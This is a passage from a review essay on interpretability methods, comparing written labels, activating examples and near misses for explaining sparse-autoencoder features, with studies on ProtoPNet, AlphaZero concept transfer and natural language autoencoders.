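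The least activating photographs in Borowski and colleagues' experiments came from the far end of the scale and were not near misses, so they give little information about where a channel starts to respond.

Near misses should also expose rules that are too broad. Delisle and Tan tested descriptions of SAE features this way. For each of eight models, they had a language model describe each of 100 randomly chosen active features from activating examples only. A different language model then used each description to tell activating passages from inactive ones. The inactive passages were either random or "harder negatives", on which a feature with a similar decoder direction fires.

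The score is the AUROC, the chance that the judge ranks a random activating passage above a random inactive one. Guessing scores 0.5. These are averages over the eight models, calculated from the scores for each model, with the range in brackets:

| Describer and judge | Random inactive passages | Harder negatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen describes, Mistral judges | 0.79 (0.72–0.83) | 0.68 (0.64–0.71) |
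| Mistral describes, Qwen judges | 0.76 (0.70–0.79) | 0.68 (0.64–0.71) |

The score fell for all eight models, whichever language model wrote the descriptions. In the first row, harder negatives removed about 40% of the descriptions' advantage over guessing. They also narrowed the differences between models. Gemma-2-9B scored 0.11 higher than Pythia-160M with random negatives but only 0.03 higher with harder ones. Some of the apparent difference in interpretability between models may therefore reflect how well descriptions identify the general subject rather than the feature itself.

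The experiment shows that descriptions written from activating examples alone are often too loose to separate a feature from its neighbours. It involved no human readers, and it did not test whether people or language models learn more from a page that includes near misses. The dictionaries were small, with four times as many features as the layer has dimensions. Larger dictionaries probably contain closer neighbours, which would make the test harder.

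Some harder negatives may be unfair, because no description could separate them from the activating passages. In their work on the DECODE tool, Kim and colleagues describe a case of incoherent splitting, in which two features fire on different sets of mathematical terms with no discernible distinction between the sets. Near misses can't teach the reader a rule when there isn't one, but they can show that a label such as "mathematical terms" will be wrong for about half of those terms if the two features divide them evenly.

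### How few pages show them

A typical dashboard shows only passages where the feature fired somewhere, so the reader never sees similar passages where it stayed off. The only negative examples are the uncoloured tokens around each firing. These can be useful, since a passage with "golden" highlighted and "retriever" unmarked shows that the feature does not respond to the dog's full name.

Neuronpedia's list of similar features is a partial substitute for near misses. A reader can open a similar feature's page and use its examples as candidate near misses, but has to paste them into the test box to see whether the original feature also fires on them.

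Researchers sometimes use negative examples without showing them to readers, as Bricken and colleagues did when they had Claude label features. This improves the label but doesn't help a reader who sees only the activating examples.

Tian and colleagues come closer to a teaching page with dashboards that show four activating examples beside four new texts that a language model wrote to resemble them. If the feature doesn't activate on the new texts, the reader can compare the two sets and look for what the new texts lack. The new texts can also reveal a pattern that a description missed. The paper displays eight randomly chosen features that activated on at least 80% of the texts written for them but had an automated interpretability score of 0.6 or less. Most looked interpretable to Tian and colleagues, but eight features are too few to show how common this is.

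### Similar to the network, similar to the reader

All these methods need a measure of similarity, and the examples they choose depend on whether it reflects what the model or a person finds similar. If the kernel gave 1 for every pair of texts, five pieces of code would have a discrepancy of zero and the recipes would never appear as a criticism. For photographs, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo used a kernel based on an image network's representations. Jitkrittum listed the effect of this choice as an open question. Near misses have the same problem, because features with nearby decoder directions are similar to the model but may not seem similar to a person.

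Research on prototype networks shows how much the two kinds of similarity can differ. *This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, an image classifier that compares parts of a new photograph with prototypes, which are patches from training photographs. It classifies a bird by how closely its parts match the prototypes, and it can show the matching patches as its explanation. The paper reports that the patches nearest to a prototype generally share a meaning. For example, those nearest to one prototype were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and those nearest to another were all yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers.

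Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, point out that this explanation works only if the network represents two patches similarly exactly when they look alike to a person. They tested both directions of this condition on three ProtoPNets trained to recognise 200 bird species.

In one experiment, researchers chose a prototype that matched a sensible part of a photograph, such as the bird's head. They altered small areas of the photograph by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps, too little for a person to notice. The changes moved the match to a place that made no sense. In one case, the prototype of a head matched the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than it had with the real head. The network still labeled every altered photograph with the right species.

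In the other experiment, which involved no deliberate attack, Hoffmann and colleagues trained the networks after applying heavy JPEG compression to the photographs of half the species, as might happen if a dataset came from several sources. They then gave the networks a compressed and an uncompressed version of the same test photograph. The two look almost identical to a person, but the similarity to the best-matching prototype dropped sharply for the uncompressed one. The networks had learned to rely partly on traces of compression, but a person could not have learned this from the explanation. They would have seen two birds' heads and concluded that the shape of the head mattered.

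Hoffmann and colleagues use their results to urge caution, but don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They show selected cases, and report that some training methods make the networks more robust but less accurate. They consider the problem more serious in fields such as medical imaging, where people can't easily tell that a match is absurd.

The compression experiment is more relevant to dashboards, because ordinary text also has properties that readers overlook, such as unusual spaces or the way a word splits into tokens. If all of a feature's examples came from one website, the feature might be responding to the site's formatting while the reader notices only the shared subject. More examples from the site would not help. The bird photographs suggest a remedy, because the two versions of each photograph look the same to a person but get different scores from the network. A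 page that paired an activating passage with a nearly identical one on which the feature stays off would show the reader that the feature depends on a difference they had overlooked.

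## Can examples convey what a sentence cannot?

Examples can probably convey things that a sentence leaves out, but there is little evidence for this, and the best-known case comes from chess, not from feature dashboards. Readers also have to work out the rule behind the examples themselves, and a sentence is much easier to search for, share and disprove.

### What a label loses

A person or a language model writes a label by condensing a feature's examples, usually into one sentence, and some detail is lost. The label "idioms" is correct for the Gemma 2 feature described earlier, but a reader can't tell from it which word of a new idiom will activate the feature. Twenty examples would give the reader at least some basis for a guess.

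Readers who rely on a label are also exposed to the explainer's mistakes. Suppose an explainer finds the right rule for 85% of features, and readers understand a correct sentence as intended 90% of the time. Readers of labels then get the right rule for 76.5% of features. If they could have found it from the examples for 80% of features, the labels leave them slightly worse off. If the explainer is right for 95% of features, the figure rises to 85.5% and the labels help.

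Anyone who labels a feature also assumes that its meaning fits into a sentence. Paulo and Belrose require only that a person can tell activating inputs from non-activating ones. Similarly, most people can recognise a friend's voice but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out.

Their data give this view some support. On the same 56 features, people's accuracy at intruder detection correlated at 0.84 with Claude's accuracy at the same task, but only at 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores, both of which depend on a written label. The human scores are the same in all three comparisons, so noise in them can't explain the gap. But the tasks differ in other ways. The detection test, for example, doesn't highlight any tokens, so the label may not account for the whole gap.

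### Four grandmasters and no labels

If some ideas are easier to show than to describe, an expert should be able to learn one from examples alone. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and plays far better than any person.

AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. The researchers compared the network's activations along a continuation it preferred with those along a worse one. They then looked for a direction, with as few nonzero weights as possible, along which activations were higher throughout the better continuation. Positions where the same direction separates better continuations from worse ones are examples of one concept.

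They kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from some of these positions and apply it to others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. To find ideas that people don't already have, they also required activations from AlphaZero's own games to reconstruct the concept's direction better than activations from human games did, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

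Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in three phases. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They next studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They never saw a label for any concept, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives the counts for each player:

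| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net total of 11 whole puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

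The study also had no control group, such as grandmasters who spent the middle phase studying AlphaZero's analysis of unrelated positions. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning that AlphaZero tends to choose surprising moves. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that players at this level look for such moves anyway. They did compare a concept's positions with random ones when training the weaker version of AlphaZero. It learned more from the concept's positions, but these also improved its play on random positions, so part of the benefit to the network was general.

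Schut and colleagues say that it is difficult to label the concepts without oversimplifying them. They describe one as using tactical motifs to exploit an opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends. One grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four, and the description alone probably couldn't have helped anyone choose a move. But nobody in the study learned from descriptions, so it can't show that examples work better. The puzzles also came with worked solutions, which a dashboard's examples lack. The researchers also say it is not immediately clear what two examples of the same concept have in common, so the grandmasters may have learned one idea or several loosely related ones.

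### Which explanations people like

People seem to like examples. In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) recruited 455 people online and collected 4,970 judgements about four classifiers. For each question, participants saw an input, the classifier's answer and two explanations, and picked the better explanation. One kind of explanation showed the training examples whose activations were most similar to the input's. The others marked the parts of the input that mattered most to the classifier.

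| Task | Examples chosen when offered | Most popular alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objects in photographs | 89.6% | 50.8% (heat map) |
| Spoken words | 70.9% | 48.1% (heat map) |
| Heartbeat recordings | 84.8% | 42.0% (heat map) |
| Mood of a tweet | 43.7% | 70.4% (highlighted words) |

Examples did worst on text, where the most similar training tweets could seem unrelated to the tweet being explained. Feature dashboards for language models partly avoid this problem because they highlight words in their examples.

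These percentages measure preference, and people can prefer an explanation that teaches them nothing. Participants did not have to predict what a classifier would do. Jeyakumar and colleagues point out that a heat map for a picture of an aeroplane might mark the sky because the classifier relies on it, while a person might prefer to see the aeroplane marked. People could therefore reject an accurate explanation. The Bayesian teaching experiments also found a difference between liking examples and learning from them. Jeyakumar and colleagues did not offer written explanations or ask about units inside a network.

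### Sentences against pictures

A direct comparison of labels and examples has to give readers one or the other and then test them on the same prediction task. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Activation to Intervention* for SAE features of two image networks, with the language model GPT-5.6-Terra as the reader. They tested 1,000 features for each combination of network and image collection. For each feature, they built five pairs of photographs that the network represents similarly overall but that differ sharply in the feature's activation. The reader had to pick the photograph with the higher activation, so guessing would be right half the time.

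The reader saw the feature's strongest images with the active regions coloured, or one sentence that the same model had written from those images. In another condition, it saw the strongest images and some of the least activating ones. These are averages over the two networks:

| What the reader saw | Birds and cars (three collections) | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sentence | 60.6% | 72.6% |
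| Strongest images | 64.6% | 73.3% |
| Strongest and least activating images | 70.6% | 75.2% |

Activating images did better than the sentence in all eight combinations of network and dataset, by 0.6 to 5.9 percentage points. The gap on ImageNet was under one point and could be noise. It was larger for birds and cars, where features tend to depend on subtle details that are hard to name. But adding images that don't activate the feature helped more than replacing the sentence with activating images did.

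A smaller test with 200 bird features suggests that a sentence can convey only part of what a varied set of images shows. In this test, the model also wrote sentences from more varied sets of images. Adding the least activating images to the most activating ones raised accuracy from 62.9% to 67.3% for the sentence and from 63.4% to 69.4% for the pictures. Gu and colleagues then added photographs edited to weaken or strengthen the feature. Accuracy with the pictures rose to 72.9%, while accuracy with the sentence stayed about the same, at 67.1%. Each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so only this last gap between pictures and sentence is clear. The sentence written from both the most and least activating images also did better than the most activating images alone, so the choice of evidence may matter as much as the format.

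The comparison favours pictures partly because the reader can match a new photograph to an old one without working out what the feature detects. It also limits the verbal explanation to one concise sentence by convention, and a paragraph that listed exceptions might close part of the gap. The reader was a language model, which may gain more or less from pictures than a person does.

No condition combined the sentence with the images. A brief search of work from 2024 to 2026 found no experiment that compared people's predictions when they were given a network feature's label, its examples, or both. The closest human studies, such as the one by Jin and colleagues, make people put the rule into words first. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people looked at five strongly activating images for each of two features, one for bare branches and one for water. They described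 each feature, then estimated its activation on ten more images. The researchers dropped the answers of anyone whose descriptions were missing or very vague for both features. This probably removed some careless participants, but it would also remove anyone who could predict the features without being able to describe them.

### Why words are still needed

Readers can take different rules from the same page of examples. The images that most strongly activate one of Gu and colleagues' bird features show pale tail feathers, but they also fit a feature for the tail's pose, for how prominent the tail is, or for birds in flight. The least activating images didn't show which rule was right. When the researchers strengthened the feature and had a second network turn the altered activations back into a picture, the tail became whiter. A reader who saw only the examples and decided the feature was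 for flight would have had no reason to doubt that rule. If that reader had written the rule down, someone else could have tested it on a flying bird with a dark tail.

Labels are also faster to read and easier to search. For a dictionary of 16,384 features, reading the examples would take about 410 hours at 90 seconds a page, while reading the labels would take about 23 hours at five seconds each. Someone looking for every feature related to deception can search the labels for that word. Examples allow a different kind of search, in which a program lists the features active on a given text, but the reader needs a suitable text to start from.

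### Sentences that identify without explaining

A sentence can, however, look more informative than it is. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this argument in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* about natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026. A natural language autoencoder uses two modified copies of a language model. The first writes a short English description of a layer's activations at one token, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that description. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt activations accurate.

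Šekrst and Geld object that a description can succeed by identifying the activations without explaining their role. Suppose the description is that the pattern occurs with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second network may need only the first part to rebuild the activations. If so, deleting the part about softening would not make the reconstruction worse, and replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is judging the reader's social class, would matter only as far as the new wording changed the rebuilt activations.

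In the Anthropic researchers' own tests, removing a true claim about the text from a description increased the error more than removing a false one, which suggests that truth matters to the score. But removing a false claim that was close to the truth also increased the error more than removing a far-fetched one. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the score rewards closeness to the activations, and that true claims do well because they are usually the closest. Both trends were noisy, and the tests covered only claims about the text, not about what the model was doing.

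The usual scores for SAE labels have a similar weakness. A label such as "the model is softening bad news" could score well just because it leads a judge to pick passages containing "sorry". A page of examples contains no claim about the model's purpose, though a reader may supply one.

Changing the model is a better test of such a claim. Šekrst and Geld cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced a "Texas" feature with a "California" one, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which is evidence that the feature stood for the state in the model's reasoning. Šekrst and Geld recommend printing the part of a description that identifies a pattern separately from the part that explains it, and marking the explanation as a hypothesis until someone has tested it.

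### Choosing a format

Examples are better than a sentence for predicting a feature's activation on inputs similar to those shown, especially when the inputs differ in ways that are hard to name. They are also better when the explainer is unreliable, or when the concept has no established name, as with AlphaZero's plans. Whichever is used, the page should include inputs that don't activate the feature.

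A sentence is better than examples for searching a large dictionary of features, or for making a claim that other people should be able to check. Only a sentence can state how a feature affects the model's output, and that claim needs evidence from an intervention.

Readers with time for both the examples and the printed sentence should probably write their own sentence from the examples first, to avoid anchoring on the printed one, and then test inputs for which the two sentences imply different activations.
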